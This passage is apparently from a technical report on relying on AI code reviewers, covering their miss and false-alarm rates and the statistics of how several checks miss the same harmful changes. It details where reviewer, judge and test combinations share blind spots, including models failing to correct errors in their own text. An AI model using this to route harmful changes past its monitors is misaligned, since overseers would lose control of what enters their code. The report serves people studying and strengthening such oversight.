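The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common bad changes are. At the corrected rates for Farrag's models when they had to explain and fix faults, about 65% of their flags would be correct if one program in ten were buggy. If one in 1,000 were buggy, fewer than 2% would be correct, even though the models would be just as good at telling buggy programs from sound ones. Buggy programs made up 59% of the test set, so a team that saw only the test results could greatly overestimate the share of its own flags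 that would be correct.

### Speed and adoption

AI reviewers are fast. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 agent-written changes that had at least one AI review. The median wait for the first review was 1.2 minutes when the author and reviewer were different products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same. Most of the changes were reviewed by the same product that wrote them, which matters if author and reviewer tend to make the same errors.

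Final decisions have also become faster in many projects. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million changes in 207 open-source projects, from before the projects had AI reviewers until after they had adopted AI agents as reviewers. In two groups totaling 78% of the projects, decisions came 2.5 and 4.5 days sooner per thousand lines of code. Decisions did not become significantly faster in the remaining projects, which had adopted earlier AI reviewers heavily.

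The same study found no improvement in review quality, but it measured quality by the absence of warning signs in the review process, such as a very large change or a missing description. The sign that rose most was one reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes, which appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and an average of 53% of those involving AI agents. An AI reviewer that reads every change will always trigger this warning, so the result is weak evidence of how many bugs get through.

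*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), another study by the same team, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 edits that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of the 25,673 that people suggested. They therefore adopted roughly 14,500 edits from each group, but left about 73,000 of the AI suggestions unused, compared with about 11,000 of the human ones.

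An unused suggestion isn't necessarily a false alarm. In a sample of 383 unused AI suggestions, 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary, but for another 24.0% the developer had applied a different fix. The sample came from conversations in which somebody had replied, so it may not represent the suggestions that developers silently ignored.

Projects seem to merge code changes less often when only AI has reviewed them than when only people have. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 changes from a dataset of coding agents' work. Among changes that had comments but no formal decision from a reviewer, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI had reviewed and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes the lower rate to noisy comments. In 60.2% of the 98 AI-reviewed changes that projects closed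 without merging, at most 30% of the comments contained keywords associated with important problems.

That explanation is plausible, but a serious comment may contain none of the keywords, and the researchers didn't apply the same test to the changes that projects merged. Maintainers may also have ignored some changes because they didn't want them, leaving only an AI reviewer to comment. A low merge rate could be a good sign if the AI reviewers were stopping bad changes.

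### How many bugs AI reviewers find

These field studies don't count the bugs that AI reviewers missed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) counted them in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, using 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had found half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. AI reviewers got each change and the surrounding code, with no hint that anything was wrong. Three other models then judged whether the reviewers' comments identified the known bug.

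The five highest-ranked comments from Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer, identified 71.9% of the bugs. They identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that had got through. The 64.2% is more impressive because those bugs had passed whatever checks the projects had. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. The AI reviewers were also better at finding severe bugs than minor ones.

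The number of comments a developer reads works like a threshold. Opus 5's top-ranked comment identified 42% of the bugs, and its top ten comments identified 77%. A developer who reads further down the list finds more bugs but also has to check more comments that may be wrong. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because every change in it contains a bug, and a comment about a different problem could also be right.

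Farrag's models missed only about 1% of bugs, compared with 28% for Opus 5, which is probably a stronger model than most of them. The difference in test material almost certainly explains the gap. Farrag's programs were short and self-contained, and each came with a written requirement, whereas the median change in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues involved 189 lines and belonged to a much larger program. A team therefore can't assume that a classifier's miss rate on one kind of change will hold for another.

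### What the classifier has to judge from

The nightly job that suspended paying customers was in a file outside the change, so a classifier that reads only the changed lines would miss it, as would a person who read only those lines. An AI reviewer that can search the codebase might find it. But Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines.

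They also tested AI reviewers on 800 changes from two very large private codebases at one company. The reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on these than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, but this explained just a fifth of the drop in performance. The private code also required more knowledge of the company's own systems, which models are unlikely to have seen in training.

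The AI reviewers often opened the faulty file without identifying the bug. In the open-source tests, they opened the file 95.6% of the time, commented on it 80.2% of the time and identified the bug 56.2% of the time. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code.

A classifier also needs information about what the code is for. The faulty price function adds a student discount to a voucher discount, and some businesses do combine them. Without the pricing rule, a classifier cannot reliably determine whether the function is wrong, whereas a good reviewer would ask for it. In the conversations Zhong and colleagues analysed, 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were questions about its purpose or context, while more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments reported a defect or suggested an improvement.

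When a change does state its purpose, an AI reviewer may rely on that statement too heavily. In a change to the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the change's description both explained what the code was supposed to do. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

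It is hardest to measure how well a classifier detects harm that nobody has recorded. The benchmark contains only bugs that a person noticed and then either commented on or fixed. A change that quietly sends customer records to a stranger could be included only after somebody discovered it. If a kind of harm is missing from both the training data and the test, a classifier may be bad at spotting it without scoring any lower.

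### Will better models close the gap?

The most serious objection to this is that AI reviewers are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7% of the open-source bugs. Five months later, Opus 5 reduced the miss rate from 52% to 28%. If the miss rate kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would reach 1% in late 2028. Two models are too few for a reliable forecast, and the remaining bugs are probably harder to find than the ones newer models already catch. But progress could also be faster, and AI companies have released stronger models since July.

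Better models can also raise fewer false alarms. In Farrag's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the supposedly correct programs when it had to explain and fix faults, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model in the study, worked as an agent that could run code. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 supposedly correct ones, though some of those 26 may have contained real bugs.

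Other gains come mostly from reporting more. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search 20 whole codebases for 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna went from finding 5.3% of these bugs to finding 17.3%, but its reports also rose from about 2,000 to 6,600. Only about 7% of its reports matched a known bug at every setting. The best model found 20.8% of the bugs. Searching a whole codebase is much harder than reviewing one change, so these percentages don't apply to code review.

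A panel of AI judges confirmed that 84% of the unmatched reports it checked were real bugs. But the agents found a different mix of bugs than the maintainers fixed. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' reports and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a type of input the program supports, made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes.

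Because of this uneven coverage, a better average can't justify relying on a classifier alone. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 bugs, of which five leak customer data. A model that finds everything except those five scores 99.5%. If a company's ten dangerous changes next month are all leaks of that kind, the model will let in all ten. A newer model can also miss bugs that the old one caught, even as its average improves. In some of the upgrades Yang and colleagues examined, the new model missed up to 8.9% of the bugs the old one had found, though for Opus 5 the figure was at most 1.2%.

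Asking the same model again is unlikely to correct its errors. Farrag happened to collect a second answer in 167 cases where a model had rejected a supposedly correct program, and the model rejected it again in 139. Errors that recur this often come mostly from how the model processes the program, not from chance.

To justify relying on a classifier alone, a company would need to know its miss rate for dangerous changes specifically. By the 3/*N* rule, showing that this rate is below 1% would take about 300 dangerous changes with no misses, and those changes would have to resemble the ones the company will face. Few companies have records of that many. They can write their own examples, as Clinton's team does when it tests AI reviewers with deliberately malicious changes, but those will cover only the kinds of harm the testers thought of.

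Growth in the number of changes would also offset part of any improvement. Changes are unlikely to keep increasing as fast as they did at the company that doubled its output, but if they did, there would be ten times as many by the time the miss rate reached 1%, and missed bugs would fall by about 64% instead of 96%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that today's AI reviewers can work without human supervision only on narrow changes that could do little harm. For those changes, the average score is a reasonable guide because a team can fix the bugs the reviewer misses.

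## Calculating what several checks miss together

A team that can't rely on one classifier can put another check behind it. Suppose it uses two AI reviewers, A and B, and each misses 12.5% of bad changes, or one in eight. It is tempting to assume that B will miss one in eight of the changes that A has already missed, so that together they miss only

0.125 × 0.125 ≈ 1.6%.

If ten dangerous changes arrive each month, as in the earlier example, about one would get through every six months. But the true rate could be several times higher even if both scores are accurate.

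### What the sum assumes

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the reviewers' failures are independent. For a bad change picked at random from those the team receives, this means

P(A and B both miss it) = P(A misses it) × P(B misses it).

In other words, learning that A missed a change must not make a miss by B any more or less likely.

Keeping reviewers A and B apart does not guarantee that their misses are statistically independent. They could run on different machines, never see each other's comments and still fail on the same changes, because some changes are harder to judge than others. If A misses a flaw, the change is more likely to be a hard one, so B is more likely to miss the flaw too.

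Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) distinguish two kinds of independence in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Two checks are conditionally independent if, for any particular fault, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. They are unconditionally independent if the same is true for a fault picked at random. Separating the reviewers can at best make them conditionally independent, but multiplying their average miss rates to calculate how often both miss a fault requires unconditional independence.

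The scores alone allow a wide range of joint miss rates. If A and B miss exactly the same changes, the joint miss rate is 12.5% and B adds nothing. If no change gets past both, the rate is zero.

### Easy and hard changes

Suppose 90% of bad changes are easy because the fault is visible in the changed lines, and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard because the fault depends on code elsewhere, like the nightly job that suspended paying customers, and each reviewer misses 80% of those. The average miss rate is still 12.5%:

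0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125.

Suppose also that the reviewers are conditionally independent, so that B misses 5% of the easy changes and 80% of the hard ones whatever A did. Out of 1,000 bad changes, these would get through:

| | Easy | Hard | Total | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one reviewer | 45 | 80 | 125 | 125 |
| After two | 2 | 64 | 66 | 16 |
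| After three | 0 | 51 | 51 | 2 |

Human review and automated tests together miss 6.6% of bad changes, about four times the 1.6% expected if their failures were independent. With ten bad changes a month, one would get through roughly every six weeks.

Reviewer A stops most of the easy bad changes, so 64% of the bad changes it misses are hard. Reviewer B misses 53% of the bad changes that A missed, although B scores as well as A on the full set. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate only to 5.1%, whereas it would be 0.2% if the reviewers' misses were independent. Ten such reviewers would still let through 1.1% of bad changes.

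### The correction

The same reasoning works for any number of kinds of change. Let *pᵢ* be the share of bad changes that are of kind *i*, and let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the chances that A and B miss a change of that kind. If the checks are conditionally independent, both miss it with probability *aᵢbᵢ*. The joint miss rate is the average of these products over all kinds:

joint miss rate = Σ *pᵢaᵢbᵢ*.

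Now let *ā* and *b̄* be the two average miss rates. The covariance of the two chances measures whether they tend to be above or below average on the same kinds of change:

Cov(*a*, *b*) = Σ *pᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*).

Multiplying out the brackets gives Σ *pᵢaᵢbᵢ* − *āb̄*, and rearranging gives

joint miss rate = *ā* × *b̄* + Cov(*a*, *b*).

The product of the averages is therefore correct only when the covariance is zero. In the example, both reviewers are 7.5 percentage points better than their average on easy changes and 67.5 points worse on hard ones. The covariance is

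0.9 × 0.075² + 0.1 × 0.675² ≈ 0.0506,

and adding it to the product, 0.0156, gives the joint miss rate of 0.0662.

Eckhardt and Lee developed this argument in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) for a different safeguard, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority answer. They assumed that the teams all worked in the same way, so an input that was hard for one was equally hard for the others. The covariance is then a variance, which can't be negative. The versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

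The calculation used a distribution of difficulty that seemed plausible, because no data on how difficulty varies were available. Using five versions instead of one made failures about 100 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, failures would have been more than 100,000 times rarer. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures.

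Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. One team may then find easy what another finds hard, so the covariance can be negative and the versions can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues later applied both results to checks that look for faults in a single program, which is closer to what a team does when it reviews a change.

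Under this formula, choosing checks by their average scores can produce a worse combination. Suppose the team replaces B with a check that misses half of the bad changes of every kind. The covariance is now zero, and the joint miss rate is 0.125 × 0.5, or about 6.3%. That is slightly better than the 6.6% with B, even though B alone misses only a quarter as many bad changes as its replacement.

Improving the reviewers' individual scores may also do little to lower the joint miss rate. If A and B each missed 1% of easy changes instead of 5%, each reviewer's overall miss rate would fall from 12.5% to 8.9%, but the joint miss rate would fall only from 6.6% to 6.4%, because nearly all the changes that both reviewers miss are hard.

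### Checks with different weaknesses

Suppose the team keeps reviewer A and replaces B with a test suite. The suite runs the nightly job, so it misses only 5% of the faults that are hard for A. But it has few tests of whether one customer can read another's data. Such faults make up a different 10% of bad changes, and the suite misses 80% of them. Reviewer A misses only 5% of them, because the missing access check is visible in the changed lines. Each check still misses 12.5% of bad changes on average.

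| Kind of bad change | Share | A misses | Tests miss | Both miss, as a share of all bad changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Hard for A | 10% | 80% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Hard for the tests | 10% | 5% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.0% |

The joint miss rate is 1.0%, below the 1.6% for independent checks and slightly better than ten reviewers like A. The overlap between the checks' weaknesses therefore matters as much as their average scores. Anthropic gives each AI reviewer a narrow subject, which could help if the subjects cover one another's gaps. Clinton also mentions giving the reviewers separate contexts, but this only stops them from influencing one another.

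These figures are invented, but Littlewood and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real experiment. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs. The analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested the programs. Fifteen percent of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

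| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader's miss rate | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Average tester's miss rate | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| One reader and one tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One reader and one tester, using the formula | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The covariance was slightly positive for Program 1 and negative for Program 2, and in both programs the mixed pair did better than two people using the same method. This is good evidence for combining code review with testing. However, the joint figures were calculated, because each student used only one method, and the calculations assume conditional independence. Sixteen faults are also too few to predict how modern checks will combine. The failures of AI systems may overlap more. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found that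 AI-written programs failed together on nearly four times as many inputs as expected if they failed independently.

Littlewood and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if two readers would do as well as two testers, then one reader and one tester will do better than either pair, unless, for each fault, both methods are equally likely to miss it. If the two pairs would not do equally well, a team might do better by using a very good check twice than by pairing it with a poor one.

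A joint miss rate also gives every bad change equal weight. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formula works if faults are weighted by how often they make a program fail, and a team concerned with containment could weight them by harm instead. Suppose 80% of the most harmful changes are hard for both AI reviewers to catch. The pair would then miss 51% of those changes, but only 6.6% of bad changes overall.

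### Planting known defects

A team rarely knows the miss rate for each kind of change, so it usually can't apply the formula. It can measure the joint miss rate directly by planting defects, as in the code review experiments, and counting the ones that get past every check.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes such a test on AI-written scientific code. An automated gate and a reviewing agent, called the co-lead, together stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. The gate could not detect six of the defects, so only the co-lead could stop those, and without its review most of the 65 would have entered the code. The miss rate was 1.5%, but because the sample is small, the true rate for defects like these could be as high as 7%, at the same 95% confidence level as the 3/*N* rule.

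The test also checked why the co-lead had rejected the changes with planted defects. In 44 of 46 cases, the co-lead cited the planted defect. This step is worth copying, because a reviewer that blocks a change over an unrelated problem might have approved the same defect in a change without that problem.

Planted faults can also help a team estimate how many real ones remain. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found 73% of them, so there were originally 300 and 81 remain. But if the testers found only half of the real faults, 219 remain. The team also has to remove the 27 planted faults that the testers missed.

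Planted faults aren't always easier to find than real ones. The software engineer John Musa objected that they are much easier to find, according to Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. But in *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, researchers planted errors one at a time in 17 Pascal programs, producing 408 faulty versions. Some planted errors and some original ones were extremely hard to find. Difficulty varied widely within both groups, so a team can't assume a single detection rate for either. Occasionally, a planted error corrected an original one.

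The method of planting faults matters too. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* compared faults planted by four tools with a collection of real bugs. The best tool's faults behaved like 76% of the real bugs, and the worst tool's like 10%. A planted fault whose code looked like a real bug's did not necessarily behave like that bug.

To measure joint misses, a team needs to plant defects with the same share of hard cases as real changes have. Suppose the team with reviewers A and B plants 100 defects and, without realising it, makes them all easy. The pair misses only 0.25% of easy defects, so it has a 78% chance of catching all 100. If it does, the team would conclude from the 3/*N* rule that the joint miss rate is at most 3%, when for real changes it is 6.6%.

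Using recorded bugs avoids the need to imitate real ones, but it can leave out the hardest. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 584 cases with known defects, and the best systems find about a third. A language model selected the defects that a reviewer could reasonably detect, and the paper acknowledges that it may have removed some that a human could catch. This filter could remove many of the cases that get past several checks at once.

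### Estimating what neither check found

A team can also estimate the number of undiscovered defects without planting any, with a method biologists use to count animals. The biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group is marked, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

With two checks, the defects that one check finds act as the marked animals. Suppose a human reviewer finds 40 defects in a body of code, a test suite finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The tests found 20 of the reviewer's 40 defects, or half. If the two checks are independent, the tests should also have found half of all the defects, so the total is

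40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together, the checks found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different defects, which leaves 10 undiscovered. The joint miss rate is 10/60, or about 17%.

The two lists have to come from separate work. A reviewer who has already seen the test results may report some defects only because the tests found them, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. False alarms raise the estimate. If six of the 30 defects from the tests were false alarms that the reviewer didn't report, the estimated total would be 40 × 24 / 20 = 48, with four undiscovered.

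Even if two checks work separately and raise no false alarms, the estimate will be too low if the same defects are easy for both to find. For the 1,000 bad changes in the earlier example, A and B would each find 875, and about 816 would be on both lists. The estimated total would be 875 × 875 / 816, or about 938. Since A and B would have found 934 between them, the team would think that only four were left, when there would actually be 66. With reviewer A and the test suite, whose weaknesses differ, the team would estimate that 17 were left, when there would actually be 10.

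Briand and colleagues tested several versions of this method on real inspection results from NASA, where software professionals had looked for defects in requirements documents. The estimates were usually too low. With four or five inspectors, the better versions, which allowed some defects to be harder to find than others, had typical errors of 5% to 16%. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, so a team with only two checks is using the method where it performed worst.

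A team may not be able to tell from the results that the estimate is wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the overlap between three incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. When the simulated logs lost records one by one, the 95% range contained the true number about 95% of the time. When the losses were a fifth higher for actions that one log could never record, this fell to 19%, although the ranges were barely wider. In a live test with real losses, the range contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that Theodoro scored, after setting aside 23 others for problems with the records. The method can work, but only if the team has good reasons, from outside the estimate, to believe the method's assumptions.

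A team with only two lists can at least calculate how much its answer depends on assuming that the checks are independent. In the example with 40 and 30 finds, the tests found 20 of the reviewer's defects and missed 20, so their odds of finding one were 1 to 1. They also found 10 defects that the reviewer had missed. The team can't tell from the two lists whether the odds were the same for all the defects the reviewer missed. If they were, 10 more defects remain and the joint miss rate is 17%. If the odds were only 1 to 4, because those defects were harder to find, 40 remain and the joint miss rate is 44%.

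## Experiments on whether checks fail on the same cases

A team with only two lists of defects has to guess how often its checks miss the same defects. Researchers can plant the faults themselves or work out the right answer for every input, so they have less to guess. They have compared people who read code with people who test it, programs that different people wrote for the same task, and AI judges that graded the same material.

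### Reading code and running it

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985), 32 professional programmers and 42 students looked for 34 faults in four small programs. Each person used three methods, each on a different program. Code readers worked out what each part of the program did and compared it with the specification. Functional testers chose inputs from the specification and ran the program without reading it. Structural testers read the code, chose inputs until every statement had run, and received the specification only afterwards, to judge the results.

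The professionals found an average of 1.24 more faults per program by reading than by testing, although most of their experience was in functional testing and they considered it the most effective method. One group of students did equally well with reading and functional testing and worse with structural testing. The other group showed no clear difference among the methods.

The methods also differed in the kinds of fault they were good at finding:

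| Kind of fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | a function wrongly assumes something about code elsewhere | reading found more than either kind of testing |
| Control | an `if` has the wrong condition | functional testing found more than the other two |
| Omission | a necessary statement is missing | reading and functional testing found more than structural testing |
| Computation | a formula uses the wrong operator | reading found more than structural testing |

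The change that suspended paying customers contained an interface fault, because the nightly job assumed that a total would always be a number. Reading was the best method for finding such faults, but these readers had a whole small program and its specification, which a reviewer of a change often lacks.

Structural testers were poor at finding missing code, and 44% of them found none of the omissions in their program. Testers of both kinds also overlooked about 30% of the faults that their own tests had made visible in the program's output, so judging test results by eye is an imperfect check.

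These differences suggest that reading and testing could make up for each other's weaknesses. But Basili and Selby didn't measure how much the defects found by each method overlapped, because no participant used two methods on the same program. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997) repeated the comparison with 47 students and small C programs. The three methods were about equally effective alone and "much more effective" in combination.

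A large gain from combining methods doesn't show that their misses are independent. Two methods that each find half of the faults will together find three quarters if their misses are independent, but finding two thirds would still be a big improvement on half. The railway-signalling experiment gives better evidence because Littlewood and colleagues calculated the overlap and found that a reader and a tester together missed fewer faults than two people using the same method. In *What do we know about defect detection methods*, Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) compared 12 studies of inspection and testing and found the results somewhat inconclusive, but thought the methods might complement each other because they find different types of defect.

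### Programs that fail together

Researchers have measured joint failures more precisely for programs than for reviewers, because a computer can run many programs on the same million inputs. Most of this work concerns N-version programming, the majority-vote safeguard that Eckhardt and Lee analysed.

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. According to Ron and colleagues, 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced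 most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometry.

Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models in five agent systems, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. On the million inputs, 27 of these programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently.

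That ratio of about four to one understates how alike the programs were, because one very bad program raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. The 17 Rust programs, which did not include that one, failed together on 419 inputs, when about five would be expected if they failed independently.

The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, two others both failed on another 10, and the only other program with any failures failed on inputs that no other program did. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so it is not surprising that so many of these programs passed.

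The main cause was a mistake in how agents checked two of the launch conditions, which require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

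Switching to a different agent did little to avoid shared failures. Among pairs of failing programs, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%). The experiment used only one specification, which researchers already knew produced shared faults, so other tasks may show less overlap.

### Voting on 224 problems

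Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered far more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest.

A single solution passed all its tests 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three versions and 91% with five. To judge these gains, Nogueira and colleagues divided them by the gain that voting would have brought if the versions had failed independently:

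| Versions in the vote | Share of possible gain, three versions | Share of possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Any mix | 43% | 44% |
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| All in one programming language | 37% | 37% |
| All from one style of prompt | 41% | 42% |

Using several models mattered most, though the choice of models also mattered. Rewording the prompt made little difference. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five. The most reliable pair passed all the tests 97% of the time, but GPT-OSS alone passed them all 98% of the time. A team that can identify its best model may therefore do better using it alone than letting weaker models outvote it.

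Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allowed. On these, 72% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 66% on ordinary tests. This is discouraging for containment, which depends on the rare cases.

Two programs that are wrong for the same reason can fail different tests, so counting shared failures on a few tests can make their weaknesses look unrelated. The researchers read about 650 faulty solutions to 15 of the problems. For one problem about connected areas on a grid, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of using totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values lay.

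The calculation treats all tests within a group as equally hard, so some of the overlap comes from some tests being harder than others. That matters for explaining the failures, but the vote still gives the wrong answer whatever made the versions fail together. The 12 models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The researchers had also excluded problems that nearly all solutions passed or failed.

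### From authors to judges

Joint failure rates for programs can't substitute for a reviewer's miss rate, because a reviewer sees the author's code. To avoid the circle mistake, an author has to think of the right kind of triangle unprompted, while a reviewer can see the faulty formula and try it on a few triangles. But faulty code can also mislead its reader, as it did when models wrote tests that confirmed a bug.

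*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) comes one step closer to review by comparing 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.

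Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the other models' answers. The judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own provider. It also understated that of stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers on questions it had got wrong. An AI reviewer that checks a change against its own idea of the solution could make both kinds of error.

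*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models acting as judges both accept the same false claim. It tested 15 models on material ranging from simple facts to film reviews. After adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, the average pair jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims. Independent errors would have produced 9.3%, so correlation between the judges' errors added 4 percentage points. In this experiment, the judges' individual error rates therefore contributed more to joint acceptance than the correlation did.

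Correlation between errors matters most for accurate checks, which are the ones a team would want to rely on. Suppose the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.25, about the average Gorbett and colleagues found. Two judges that each accept 30% of false claims would both accept 9% of them if their errors were independent, and about 14% with this correlation. For judges that each accept only 1%, the correlation raises the share both accept from 0.01% to about 0.26%, or 26 times as much.

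Choosing the second judge from a different model family had little effect on joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, crossing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The joint error rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn more by measuring its own pair than by checking whether the two models come from different families.

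The researchers also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A team could try this on a code change by asking whether one customer can download another's invoices and, separately, whether the code prevents it. The method can't detect shared errors when both models consistently give the same wrong answer. For the models' written answers, it caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the material.

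### Judges of different designs

If two language models make the same mistakes, a different kind of judge might help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by comparing Jev, a TypeSafe classifier that returns probabilities without explanation, with three language models that reason before they answer. The judges graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared these grades with human ones.

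Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong grades from each of seven sets of material. The language models repeated those grades in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The researchers estimated that independent errors would produce about 50%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong grade to other texts with the same human grade on the same criterion. When they used a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the models repeated its wrong grades 87% of the time, against an expected 48%.

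The selection makes these figures higher than they would be for all errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its grade 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected, depending on the material. Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable judgments. Where several people had graded the same text, they had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Code review often involves matters of taste, but a function that gives invoices to strangers is clearly faulty, so the 96% figure is a poor guide to how often judges would miss such a fault together.

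The repeated errors still undermine cascades, a common way of combining judges in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. When the cheap judge is confidently wrong, the case never reaches the second judge. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the second judge would usually have made the same error. With Jev as the first judge, their cascades gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers picked the most favourable threshold after seeing the results.

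### When a model reviews its own work

When an AI product reviews an agent's change on GitHub, the same product usually wrote the change. A direct test of this arrangement would have several models write code and then review their own and one another's. None of these studies did that, but *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated one part of the problem using mathematics and logic.

Tsui placed the same error, such as a statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in a user's message or in a model's own earlier text, then let the model continue. The 14 tested models that did not reason at length before answering often corrected the error when it came from the user but left it alone when it appeared to be their own.

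Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own text, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for the 14 models was 64.5%. Because the errors were the same in both places, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

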